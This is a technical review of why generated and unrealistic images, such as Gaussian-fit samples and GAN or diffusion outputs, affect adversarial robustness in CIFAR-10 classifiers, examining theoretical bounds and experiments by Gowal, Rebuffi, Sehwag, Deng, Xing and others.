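Training on the generated data doesn't find it. A generated point x counts as correct only if the classifier gives x's label to everything from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5. To get a point just below zero right, the classifier must therefore output −1 almost up to 0.5, but to get a point at 0.8 right, it must output +1 from 0.3 to 1.3. The table shows the errors for classifiers that switch from −1 to +1 at different places.

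| Classifier switches at | Negative generated points lost | Positive generated points lost | Robust error on generated data | Robust error on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | 2.5% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 91.25% | 3.75% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 90.5% | 4.5% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The best fit switches from −1 to +1 at 0.5. More complicated functions can't fit better, because getting a positive point x right means getting every negative point between x − 1 and 0 wrong, and those always have more weight. Every best fit therefore outputs −1 just below 0.5. An attacker can move the real image at 0.8 to 0.3, where it is misclassified, and can cause the same error for every real image in the positive class. Without an attack, the classifier that switches at 0.5 makes no mistakes on real data.

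The lowest possible training error here is 5%, but the proof requires zero. One way to fix this is to require that **generated points with different labels lie more than 2ε apart**. A classifier can then give everything within ε of a generated point that point's label. Two generated points within ε of the same spot are at most 2ε apart, so they have the same label, and the training error can reach zero. The rest of the proof works if coverage means that the generator gives positive probability to every set of images that has positive probability in the real data. The new requirement replaces the ban on adversarial samples, since the new requirement and coverage together imply that ban.

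This requirement is much harder to meet because a Gaussian distribution reaches every point of the space it occupies, so wherever the labeller changes its answer, differently labelled points lie arbitrarily close together. In a finite sample of a million Gaussian images, two with different labels probably always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one value. But a finite sample can't provide coverage, and coverage is doubtful even for the full distribution. Gowal and colleagues' Gaussian fit varies each class along only 200 directions in a space of 3,072, so it gives zero probability to photographs with detail outside those directions. Even when repaired, Proposition 2 at most makes it plausible that a large network can tolerate many unrealistic images. It doesn't prove that Gaussian samples should help.

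Adding original images to the training data can remove the problem. In the counterexample, the best fit becomes fully robust once more than 9/14 of the training data, or about 64%, comes from the real distribution. Below that share, the unrealistic points just left of zero still outweigh the real ones.

### Bounds based on distance

No generator matches the real distribution exactly, so it would be more useful to know how much a small mismatch reduces robustness. Gowal and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Lee and Raginsky, which bounds the adversarial risk using the Wasserstein distance between the training distribution and the real one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

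The reasoning behind such bounds is short. Suppose that moving an image by one unit changes the loss by at most K. The worst loss within the perturbation limit then also changes by at most K, because the set of allowed perturbed images moves along with the image. If the mass moves only within classes, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{worst-case loss}\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\big[\text{worst-case loss}\big]+K\,W(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

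Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, prove a version that doesn't depend on K. They define the average robustness of a classifier h as the mean distance from an image to the nearest point that h gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

If both distributions contain the classes in the same proportions, then for every classifier

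$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal{D}})\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

where cwd, the conditional Wasserstein distance, is the Wasserstein distance within each class, averaged over the classes. To prove it, pair each real image x with a generated image x″ of the same class so that the average distance is as small as possible. If the nearest adversarial example for x″ is at distance r, then it is at most r + d(x, x″) away from x. Averaging over all pairs gives one half of the inequality, and swapping the two distributions gives the other.

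A classifier's robustness on real images is at least its robustness on the generated images it was trained on, minus two penalties. One is for generalising from a finite sample to 𝒟̂, and the other is for the shift from 𝒟̂ to 𝒟. Training on the original images has no shift penalty but a large generalisation penalty. Training on generated images adds a shift penalty of up to cwd, but reduces the generalisation penalty because a generator can supply as many samples as needed. Sehwag and colleagues' theorem limits only the shift penalty, so it can't show on its own that generated data will help.

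If a share p of the training distribution is real and the rest is generated, the bound falls to (1 − p)·cwd. Sehwag and colleagues expect this to make little difference, because generated images usually far outnumber real ones. However, the trainer can choose the share of originals in each batch, α, regardless of the sizes of the two datasets. At α = 0.8, the bound is a fifth as large.

They show that no smaller bound can hold for every classifier and every pair of distributions. Moving each real image part of the way towards its nearest adversarial example lowers average robustness by exactly the average distance moved. They leave open whether some training algorithm does better on average. In a numerical check, they varied the means and covariances of ten classes, each a 128-dimensional Gaussian, and robustness never changed by more than the bound allows.

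One weakness of the bound in practice is that it concerns the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, while benchmarks measure the share of images still classified correctly under attacks of a fixed size. Suppose the average distance is 0.04 and the attack size is 8/255, or about 0.031. Robust accuracy would be 100% if every image were at exactly the average distance, but 50% if half were at 0.08 and the other half at zero.

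The other weakness is that the bound is of little use unless the generated images match real ones to within about a few hundredths of the pixel range, the size of the changes that robust classifiers resist. Blurry Gaussian samples almost certainly don't match that closely, so training on them could destroy all robustness without violating the bound, and the bound can't explain why they help. The distance is also hard to compute from samples. Sehwag and colleagues replace it with a proximity score that puts a lower limit on the distance, so a good score doesn't prove that the distance is small.

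### Unlabelled data from another domain

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ask how far unlabelled data can be from the target distribution and still help. They extend Schmidt and colleagues' two-Gaussian model by passing the Gaussian samples through a nonlinear map, as many image generators do. The learner uses self-training, as in Carmon and colleagues' analysis, but its unlabelled examples come from a different domain.

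Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the class centres in the target domain and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ those in the other domain. The result depends on how far the centres have shifted relative to the gap between them:

$$d_\nu=\frac{\max\big(\|\tilde\mu_1-\mu_1\|,\ \|\tilde\mu_2-\mu_2\|\big)}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}$$

If d_ν is below a constant that is at most ¼, and the spread of the data is similar to that in the original model, a fixed number of labelled examples and a number of unlabelled examples proportional to ε²√d·log d are enough to bring the robust error down to 1%. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the same number of unlabelled examples as would be needed from the right domain. If d_ν may be ½ or more, the robust error in the worst case is at least 49%, which is hardly better than guessing. The theorems don't settle what happens between these two limits.

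Large shifts can be harmless if the same features distinguish the classes in both domains. Suppose the classes differ in only m of the d coordinates, and these coordinates are the same in both domains. The learner can then use the unlabelled data to find them and ignore the rest. The number of labelled examples it needs grows with √m instead of √d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Deng and colleagues also prove that data from another domain can be at least as good as data from the right one. In their example, every coordinate of the class centre is 2ε in the target domain and ε in the other. The centres point in the same direction, so in the theorem's limit both datasets lead to nearly the same linear classifier. The other domain has a clear advantage when it lacks features that an attacker can reverse. For example, if the target class centre is 3ε in one coordinate and 0.5ε in ten others,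 the attacker can reverse each of the ten weak coordinates but not the strong one. A learner that uses the class centre of the target data as its weights has a margin of about 1.03ε/σ under attack. If the other domain lacks the weak features, the same learner trained there uses only the strong coordinate and has a margin of 2ε/σ.

Unrealistic data could help for this reason if it leaves out fragile features. Blurry images may leave them out, but none of these theorems proves that they do. Moreover, this learner only averages its examples, whereas adversarial training might discard the weak features even without the unrealistic data.

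Deng and colleagues collected 500,000 images within hours by searching Bing with keywords for the CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labelled only 68% of them correctly. Adding them to the training data still raised robust accuracy, measured under PGD rather than AutoAttack, to 58.8%, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. On SVHN, they added random noise to extra digit images, and the gain in robustness from these images shrank as the noise increased.

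Their closeness condition is hard for a fitted generator to meet. Take the two Gaussian clouds in 3,072 dimensions with noise of standard deviation d^(1/4), and let the generator use the average of n labelled examples as its class centre. Its d_ν is then about

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},\qquad r=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which falls below ¼ only when n exceeds 3√d, or about 166. With that many examples, the plain average is already almost perfectly robust. The theorem therefore supports using data from a nearby source, but doesn't show that a generator can replace missing examples.

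### Label errors and generator errors

In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Xing, Song and Cheng analysed the whole procedure, with n₁ real and n₂ generated examples, in linear and logistic regression. They split the final model's excess risk (its adversarial risk minus the lowest achievable) into a term for wrong pseudo-labels, a term for the generator's wrong distribution, and a cross term.

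In ordinary training, pseudo-labelled data doesn't help in this theoretical model, because with unlimited generated examples the trained model just reproduces the labeller. Under attack, the labeller's errors matter less, because the adversarial loss is more sensitive to the parameters being trained than to those that produced the labels. The excess risk from labelling errors is therefore lower than the excess risk of adversarial training on the real examples alone, and the advantage grows with the strength of the attack.

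There is also more to learn from unlabelled inputs when training has to be robust. Suppose Y = θ₀·X + noise, where X has a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The best ordinary model is θ₀ whatever the value of Σ. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best model is

$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

for some positive λ_ε that depends on the attack. Take two independent features with variances 1 and 0.01, and let λ_ε be 0.1. The robust model keeps 91% of the ordinary weight on the feature that varies widely but only 9% on the other, which a small perturbation can easily overwhelm. To find these weights, the learner has to know how the inputs vary, and unlabelled examples can show that. Xing and colleagues prove that uncertainty about Σ puts a lower limit on the error of any robust estimator, even if θ₀ is known.

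The generator cost consists of a bias and a variance. If each generated example has weight w relative to a real one, it behaves roughly like

$$\frac{(w n_2 b)^2+n_1v_1+w^2n_2v_2}{(n_1+w n_2)^2}$$

Here b measures how strongly correctly labelled generated data pulls the parameters away from their best values, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the real and generated examples. A few generated examples reduce the variance and add little bias, but many examples from a poor generator do the opposite.

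For instance, let n₁ be 1,000, both variances 1, and b = 0.1. Without generated data the cost is 0.001. Fifty generated examples at full weight reduce it slightly, to 0.000975, but a thousand raise it to 0.003. With unlimited generated data, the best choice is to give that data a total share of

$$\frac{1}{1+n_1b^2/v_1}$$

or about 9%, which reduces the cost to 0.00091. This share is never zero, however large b is. Even a very poor generator deserves some weight, which is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a small gain from random images. Xing and colleagues prove more generally that, with the best weight, a larger n₂ always helps.

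They tested weighting on photographs, using 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Half of the additional images showed aeroplanes or cars, and the other half came from the remaining eight classes, to imitate a poor generator. The table gives the average accuracy under attack over ten runs.

| Additional images | Equal weights | Weight adjusted during training | Best fixed weight |
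|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.5% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| 18,000 | 86.2% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Bias outweighing the reduction in variance would explain the drop at 2,000 images with equal weights, but the standard error there is 1.7 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Adjusting the weight helped most with 2,000 images and hardly at all with 200.

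The main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the real examples. A generator fitted to the training set does not meet this assumption, so the data it generates removes less error than the formula suggests, and sometimes none.

### Can a fitted generator add information?

A general objection is that generated images can't add any information about the world, because the generator depends on the training set. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, no processing of a dataset can increase the information it contains about its source.

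This is correct, but like Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, it leaves room for improvement if the learner uses data inefficiently or the generator has a correct assumption built in that the learner lacks.

A simple example shows how generated data can help or hurt. Suppose a learner estimates the centre of a distribution by taking the median of n measurements. If the data are normally distributed, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's, so the learner doesn't use all the information in its data. If the learner instead receives a million samples from a normal distribution fitted to the same measurements, the median of those samples is almost exactly the mean of the original measurements, which removes the excess variance. The samples add no new measurements, only the assumption that the data follow a normal distribution. If the data actually follow a Laplace distribution,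 which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same procedure doubles the variance, because it effectively replaces the median with the mean, which is a worse estimator for that distribution.

Xing and colleagues prove a result of this kind for robust learning. In their regression model, the covariance between two features shrinks with the distance between them. A generator built on this assumption estimates Σ from the training set more accurately than the sample covariance does. With enough features, the error from the generator becomes negligible compared with the error from the labels. They point out that ordinary adversarial training has no simple way to use this knowledge about the inputs, whereas a generator can incorporate it into its samples.

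How much a generator's assumptions add is less clear for images, because convolutional classifiers already share some of them. Even the crude Gaussian fit assumes that each class varies smoothly along a limited number of directions. The argument that learning is wasteful is mostly empirical. A training method that suffers from robust overfitting can't be making the best use of its images.

In 2025, Xing extended the analysis to two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* and found that they predict about as well as a linear model with a particular ℓ2 penalty on its weights. This setting is still much simpler than a deep classifier and a diffusion model trained on the same photographs. None of these theoretical results predicts how many points of robust accuracy a given generator should add.

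Experiments can test this reply to the objection. If generated images help by correcting wasteful learning, the gain should shrink as the classifier's training method improves. If they help through the generator's assumptions, generators fitted to the same images should differ widely in how much they help. Either way, real photographs should help more than generated ones, because each one adds information that no generator could have taken from the training set.

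## Experiment: random and other unrealistic images as training data

If generated images help because adversarial training makes poor use of its data, they may not need to look like photographs. Gowal and colleagues tested this with a crude generator, a single Gaussian distribution for each class of CIFAR-10. They had hypothesised that additional images should be diverse and not duplicate the training set. Gaussian samples meet both requirements but are extremely blurry, so any gain can't be due to realism.

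### Making the images

The procedure has four steps for each class:

1. Write each of the 5,000 training images as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the 200 directions along which these lists vary most, and reduce each image to its 200 coordinates along them.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the coordinates.
4. Draw new coordinates from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance, turn them back into 3,072 values, and clip any value below 0 or above 1.

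With 100,000 samples for each of the ten classes, this gives a million images.

Principal component analysis chooses directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated. Before clipping, a sample of class c therefore has the form

$$x = m_c + \sum_{k=1}^{200} \sqrt{\lambda_{c,k}}\; z_k\, v_{c,k}$$

where m_c is the average image of the class, v_{c,k} is its k-th direction, λ_{c,k} is the variance along that direction, and the z_k are independent standard normal numbers. A "horse" is thus the average of all horse pictures plus random amounts of 200 fixed patterns. The fit captures the average colour at each position and the way pairs of values vary together. It captures no structure that depends on more than two values at once, such as the outline of a leg.

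The sampling code starts from a class, but an ordinary WRN-28-10 assigns each sample the pseudo-label used in training. This classifier is right on 95.68% of CIFAR-10 test photographs, but that accuracy is weak evidence of how it labels blurry samples that have no true class.

The published accounts differ on whether the researchers filtered the Gaussian images. Rebuffi and colleagues, whose preprint first described the experiment, say that each generated dataset contains the 100,000 images per class that scored highest with the ordinary classifier, out of five million samples. Gowal and colleagues say that they applied no further filtering to the Gaussian images. The preprint reports a Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones in a network's feature space, of 120.63 for the Gaussian generator and 117.62 for the dataset made from it, compared with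 2.80 for photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The later paper also gives 117.62. The difference between the generator and the dataset suggests that some selection probably took place, though perhaps only to balance the classes. If the researchers did select images by the classifier's confidence, the dataset was less random than its description suggests.

### The size of the gain

The best mixing factor was α = 0.8, which means four original images for every Gaussian one. Gowal and colleagues report training for the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10, or 20 million images. At α = 0.8, the network therefore trains on each original image about 320 times and on each Gaussian image about four times.

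Robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 55.37%, meaning 93 more of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified under attack. The attack was strong, combining the main parts of AutoAttack with a further attack aimed at each wrong class in turn. Robust accuracy improved at every share of original images between 50% and 90%, and fell when the share dropped below 50%.

This gain is not far above the variation between runs. The baseline of 54.44% comes from ten runs with a spread of ±0.39 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, another run with no real improvement would reach 55.37% about one time in forty. Two selection steps make a lucky result more likely. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each setting and kept the one that did better on 1,024 validation images, and α = 0.8 is the best of several values. Always picking the better of two runs of the same setting would add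 about 0.2 points on average, but the actual boost is smaller because the validation set is too small to identify the better run reliably. The gains at neighbouring values of α are better evidence for a real effect than the peak alone, although they all rely on the same baseline.

A more serious concern is that the two sides of the comparison may have trained differently. Rebuffi and colleagues report that networks without added data train in batches of 512, with one sudden drop in the learning rate, and average their weights with τ = 0.999. Networks with added data train for twice as many epochs in batches of 1,024, with a learning rate that falls smoothly to zero and τ = 0.995. When the group varied τ for training with ordinary flips and crops, 0.9925 worked best, so the baseline may have had the less suitable setting. Gowal and colleagues describe the same procedure for both sides, but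 they report the same baseline and gain. If Rebuffi and colleagues' description is correct, the difference in training could account for part of the 0.93-point gain.

The figure that appears in both papers almost certainly comes from a single experiment, so the second paper is not a replication. The experiment covers only one dataset, one network and one norm. Repeating it would take fairly little compute by the standards of this field. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 in 2.5 hours on 32 TPU cores, so ten runs with Gaussian data would take about 25 hours on the same hardware.

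Taken at face value, the gain is close to the 0.91 points that Rebuffi and colleagues got from MixUp and to the 1.07 points from a trained variational autoencoder, whose images are much more realistic. CutMix added 3.06 points without a generator.

### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Gowal and colleagues offer Proposition 2 as an explanation. It requires an accurate labeller, no adversarial samples, and coverage of all realistic images. In the preprint, they left the effect of violating these conditions to future work. They then tested two of them, along with the stricter condition from Proposition 1 that the generator match the real distribution.

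**Less accurate labels.** This test used a million images from DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. It varied the accuracy of the ordinary classifier that assigned the pseudo-labels. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network | No generated images | Labeller with 74.47% accuracy | Labeller with 95.68% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
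| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 58.15% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 59.83% | 63.58% |

The worse labeller makes about six times as many mistakes on test photographs, yet the smaller network keeps 59% of its gain. The larger network keeps only 42%, perhaps because it has more capacity to learn the wrong labels. Both networks still gain, so the labels don't have to be perfect in practice. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' earlier finding that robust accuracy hardly changed until nearly a quarter of the labels were wrong.

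Gowal and colleagues did not test adversarial samples separately because they expected such samples to have the same effect as wrong labels. That leaves out conflicts between differently labelled unrealistic images, which make Proposition 2 fail in the counterexample.

The group tested how a worse match to the real distribution affects robustness. Because nobody can sample from the true distribution of photographs, they used BigGAN, an image generator from 2018, as a stand-in. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN and Gaussian images and tested them on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images. Robust accuracy rose as the share of Gaussian images fell. When the training data matched the test data, networks of every size had a robust error close to zero.

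The design gives full control over the mismatch, but BigGAN images are much easier to classify robustly than photographs. In another experiment, a WRN-28-10 trained only on BigGAN images scored about 95% on unseen BigGAN images under attack, but 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. No network comes close to 95% on real photographs under attack. The amount of mismatch a network tolerates on BigGAN images may therefore not predict how much it tolerates on CIFAR-10.

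The last test varied how many of the ten classes the BigGAN images covered, from none to all. These images made up 1% of the training set, and the other 99% were always Gaussian images. Larger networks benefited more from the added classes. With all ten covered, the WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than the ResNet-18.

This is good evidence that a large network can learn from a few realistic images among many unrealistic ones. It doesn't cleanly test the theory about coverage, because a network that has never trained on realistic dogs will do better on dogs after training on some, whether or not that theory is right.

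The two mixture tests also measure how much harm Gaussian images do. Testing whether they help would require training on the same BigGAN images with and without the Gaussian ones. The original experiment made that comparison using photographs instead of BigGAN images, but only on a medium-sized network. If the proposition explains the result, the gain should be larger on the larger WRN-70-16, and a greater share of its training data could be Gaussian before accuracy fell.

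### Whether the conditions explain the gain

Gaussian samples fail the coverage condition because, apart from the effect of clipping, each class fills only a 200-dimensional slice of the image space. A rough calculation shows how far outside it photographs lie. Suppose the 200 directions capture 95% of the variance within a class, and pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about right for CIFAR-10. The part of a typical photograph that the slice misses then has a root-mean-square size of

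$$0.25\times\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.056\approx \frac{14}{255}$$

per value. Training makes predictions stable within 8/255 of each sample, so the stable regions around Gaussian samples would not reach such a photograph. The slice would have to capture more than 98% of the variance to bring the missing part below 8/255. Even then, a million random points in 200 dimensions would rarely fall near any particular picture.

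Comparisons in the feature space of the Inception network, a standard image classifier, give a similar result. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 Gaussian samples and found each one's nearest neighbour among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the other samples. For 99.65% of them, the nearest neighbour was another Gaussian sample. With a perfect generator, about a third of the nearest neighbours would come from each group. Gowal and colleagues write that generated samples, including Gaussian ones, are much more likely than MixUp images to be close to test images. For the Gaussian samples, this is true only of the ratio of test to training neighbours, since 22 samples were closest to a test image and 13 to a training image. In absolute numbers, more MixUp images were closest to a test image (391 of 10,000).

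The proposition also assumes training on generated data alone and a network of unlimited capacity. For a real network, the Gaussian data was harmful whenever it made up more than half of each batch. Randomness alone was not enough, so the later paper's more cautious heading was justified.

The explanation still fails when the original images are mixed in. They are realistic and have correct labels, but the mixture covers additional photographs only if the Gaussian samples do, so its coverage is hardly better than that of the training set alone. The conditions describe when generated data can replace real data, and they give no reason to expect that images from a different distribution will improve on a finite training set.

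Xing and colleagues' formula for bias and variance fits the results better. With unlimited generated data, a total share s of that data gives a generator cost of

$$s^2b^2+(1-s)^2\frac{v_1}{n_1}$$

where b is the bias of the generated data and v₁/n₁ is the variance left by the real examples. This is a parabola in s. If the best share is 20%, as it was here, the cost returns to its starting value at 40%. Gaussian data should then help as long as originals make up more than 60% of the batch, and hurt below that. In the experiment, the change came at about 50%, which is close for so simple a model. However, any ingredient that helps in small amounts and does damage in large ones would give a curve of roughly this shape. The formula also doesn't identify what the network gains from the images.

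### Three other explanations

**Regularisation** is the simplest candidate explanation. Any training signal that keeps a network from fitting its 50,000 images too closely may improve robust accuracy. The comparison with MixUp supports this. MixUp images and Gaussian samples gave nearly the same gain, though they have little in common except that both make the training set harder to memorise. In feature space, 90% of MixUp images have a training image as their nearest neighbour, while almost no Gaussian samples do.

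The regularisation can't consist only of showing the originals less often, because the baseline already uses early stopping and so does not have to train on them for longer than is useful. A gain of this size is also possible without preventing robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues plotted training curves for three trained generators and found that only DDPM samples prevented robust overfitting, but the autoencoder's samples still added 1.07 points.

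**Knowledge in the pseudo-labels** could also produce a gain. The ordinary classifier is right on 95.68% of clean test images, and the robust baseline on 84.32%. Each pseudo-label is the class that the ordinary classifier chose, so a million of them give the robust network information about part of that classifier's decision boundaries, even if the images don't resemble real objects. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation. If the preprint is right that the dataset kept only the highest-scoring samples, the labels would mostly mark patterns that the classifier strongly associates with a class.

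Knowledge of this kind should also improve clean accuracy, but the autoencoder's images improved only robust accuracy. This is some evidence against distillation as the main cause of gains this small, although the result may not apply to the Gaussian images.

**Smoother decisions between classes** would follow from the stability penalty in the TRADES loss. For two classes, let s(x) be the score whose logistic function gives the probability p of the first class. For small perturbations, the penalty at x is approximately

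$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\,\lVert\nabla_x s(x)\rVert_1^2$$

This expression applies to any x, realistic or not. It makes the score change more slowly around each training image. The effect is strongest where the network is undecided, because the factor p(1 − p) is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. The ten Gaussian distributions probably overlap a lot, so many samples would lie between classes, where there are few photographs. A gentler slope there could move the decision boundary further from the photographs on either side. The other term of the loss works against this because it rewards a confident answer on every sample.

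Smoothing is itself a form of regularisation, so these explanations overlap, and all of them may be partly right. They do make different predictions about further experiments:

| Change to the experiment | If the cause is general regularisation | If it is knowledge in the pseudo-labels | If it is smoothing between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label each sample with the class whose Gaussian produced it | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain mostly remains |
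| Remove the stability penalty on Gaussian images only | Some gain may remain | Gain mostly remains | Gain disappears |
| Add CutMix to both sides | Gain shrinks | Gain mostly remains | Gain may shrink |
| Use samples far from all ten classes | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks |

Changing the labels would be the easiest test, because the sampling code already records the class of each image.

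### Noisy photographs and a smoothness penalty

Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* that networks are vulnerable because most of the input space contains no training data. A network with many parameters can draw its decision boundary almost anywhere in that empty space, including very close to the data, without losing clean accuracy. They propose filling the space with unlabelled points and smoothing the network's output so that it changes slowly around them.

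They create the points by adding Gaussian noise to training images. For each image or noise point ψ, they then generate nearby points ψ_m with a tenth as much noise and penalise

$$\sum_m \frac{\lVert f(\psi_m)-f(\psi)\rVert_2}{\lVert \psi_m-\psi\rVert_2}$$

which is the average slope of the output between neighbouring points, apart from a constant factor. Only the original images contribute to the usual classification loss. The noise points have no labels at all, so they can't pass on knowledge from a labeller.

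Most of these "points outside the data" are probably recognisable photographs with grain. The method section sets the noise at three times the average distance between two images, which would make any picture unrecognisable, but the settings listed for CIFAR-10 give a standard deviation of 0.238. That is about 61/255 if it applies before the pixel values are standardised, or 15/255 if it applies after.

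To isolate the effect of the noise points, Paknezhad and colleagues compared networks trained with and without them, using a stronger penalty on the network's derivatives in both cases. They measured the average distance from a test image to the decision boundary, relative to the length of the image. Adding the noise points raised this distance from 0.0356 to 0.0398 (12%) on CIFAR-10 and by 6% on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell slightly on both.

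These figures come only from weak attacks. The distances were measured with DeepFool, which searches for a nearby decision boundary by repeatedly treating the network as linear. The other tests use PGD and FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. None of the tests uses AutoAttack. The robust accuracies count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they are higher than robust accuracy as it is usually measured.

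In some of the results, the attacks failed to find the nearest boundary. On MNIST, DeepFool measured a distance to the boundary of 5.6 times the image's length for the network trained without noise points and 10.8 times for the one trained with them. The true distances must be much smaller. The network classifies over 98% of digits correctly, and turning a handwritten 3 into a picture of a 7 changes it by at most the sum of the two images' lengths, or about twice the length of one.

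The comparison with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has a similar problem. The adversarially trained network kept 80% accuracy under FGSM but only 2.3% under PGD, so it had learned to resist little beyond the single-step attack. The penalty with noise points reached 43.6% under PGD, but beating such a weak baseline doesn't show that it can compete with properly trained robust networks.

The paper's results also raise doubts about the idea of filling empty space. When the group varied the noise from a tenth to three times its usual level, robust accuracy under FGSM and PGD stayed roughly the same, and they had no explanation for this. At the lowest level, the noise points stay very close to the original images. If robustness depended on covering more of the space, accuracy should have changed a lot. The penalty itself seems to account for most of the effect, wherever the points are.

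For the same reason, one should be cautious about the claim that noise is almost as effective as additional photographs. In that comparison, the networks trained on 128 to 512 labelled CIFAR-10 images per class, plus an equal number of unlabelled images, which were either noise points or photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. This added at most 5,120 images, and the photographs did slightly better. The large gains from extra real data in adversarial training came from hundreds of thousands of photographs, and this experiment did not compare noise with photographs at that scale.

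### Images that belong to no class

Unrealistic images can also be given labels that favor no class. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) draws half of each batch from the target dataset, with its true labels, and half from a different dataset, labeled with the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. In adversarial training, the attack perturbs both halves. For an unrelated image, it searches for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from uniform, and the network is trained to keep its prediction close to uniform despite that perturbation.

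A linear classifier with two classes shows how this could improve robustness. Let w be the weights and w·x the score. For an image whose label is half one class and half the other, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\log\big(2\cosh(w\cdot x/2)\big)\approx \log 2+\frac{(w\cdot x)^2}{8}$$

The loss is lowest when the score is zero, so training reduces the weight of any feature that varies in the unrelated images. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can increase the absolute score by ε‖w‖₁, which changes the penalty to roughly

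$$\frac{\big(|w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)^2}{8}$$

In Schmidt and colleagues' two-Gaussian model, an attacker reduces the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. Even an image unrelated to either class can therefore reduce the damage from an attack. Choosing the images takes some care, because the penalty also applies to useful features if they vary in the unrelated data. A constant in the algorithm controls the weight given to the unrelated half.

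A pseudo-label assigns an image from outside the ten classes to one of them. Uniform labels avoid this problem, which Uesato and colleagues had with poorly selected web images.

The method also helps to separate the explanations for the Gaussian result. A uniform label contains no information about the classes, so any improvement it brings can't come from a labeller's knowledge. On unrealistic images, this method trains the model to give every class equal probability, whereas the Gaussian method trains it to predict a definite class. Both train the model to keep its predictions stable under attack.

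Fractals and other images computed from a formula would make an even stricter test, because they take nothing from the training set. Gaussian samples still contain the average colours and correlations of each CIFAR-10 class, and unrelated photographs still contain natural edges and textures. If fractals with uniform labels added as much robust accuracy under AutoAttack as Gaussian samples did, with the same training schedule, the class statistics in the Gaussian fit would be unnecessary. If fractals added nothing, those statistics would matter. A gain in clean accuracy or in accuracy under a single-step attack would not be enough to tell, because either can rise without any improvement in robustness.

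## Experiment: which generators help, and what predicts it

Gowal and colleagues tried four generators on CIFAR-10, each trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier and able to produce recognisable animals and vehicles. Only two clearly added much more robust accuracy than Gaussian samples, which added 0.93 points despite containing little beyond the average colours and correlations of each class.

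### A million images from each generator

The four generators belong to three families. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, in which one network learns to compress each image into random variables and a second learns to reconstruct the image from them. After training, the second network alone generates new images from randomly drawn variables.

BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A generator turns random numbers into images, while a discriminator learns to tell those images from photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. This training doesn't force the generator to produce every kind of photograph, so a GAN can make convincing images with little variety.

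DDPM, the diffusion model, learns to remove added noise from photographs. It generates each new image by starting from pure noise and denoising it in many steps, which takes much longer than a single pass through a GAN.

For each generator, Gowal and colleagues drew 100,000 images per class, trained a WRN-28-10 on these and the original images, and reported the result for the best mixing factor α. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) means the generated images match real ones more closely.

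| Generator | Family | FID | Robust accuracy | Gain over no generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | One normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 55.37% | 0.93 |
| VDVAE | Variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2.57 | 58.17% | 3.73 |
| DDPM | Diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% | 6.29 |

VDVAE, a deep network that takes days to train, beat the Gaussian fit by 0.14 points, or 14 of 10,000 test images. That is well within the variation between training runs, which was ±0.39 points for the baseline. Gowal and colleagues also gave VDVAE and BigGAN some help by generating five million images for these two and keeping the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

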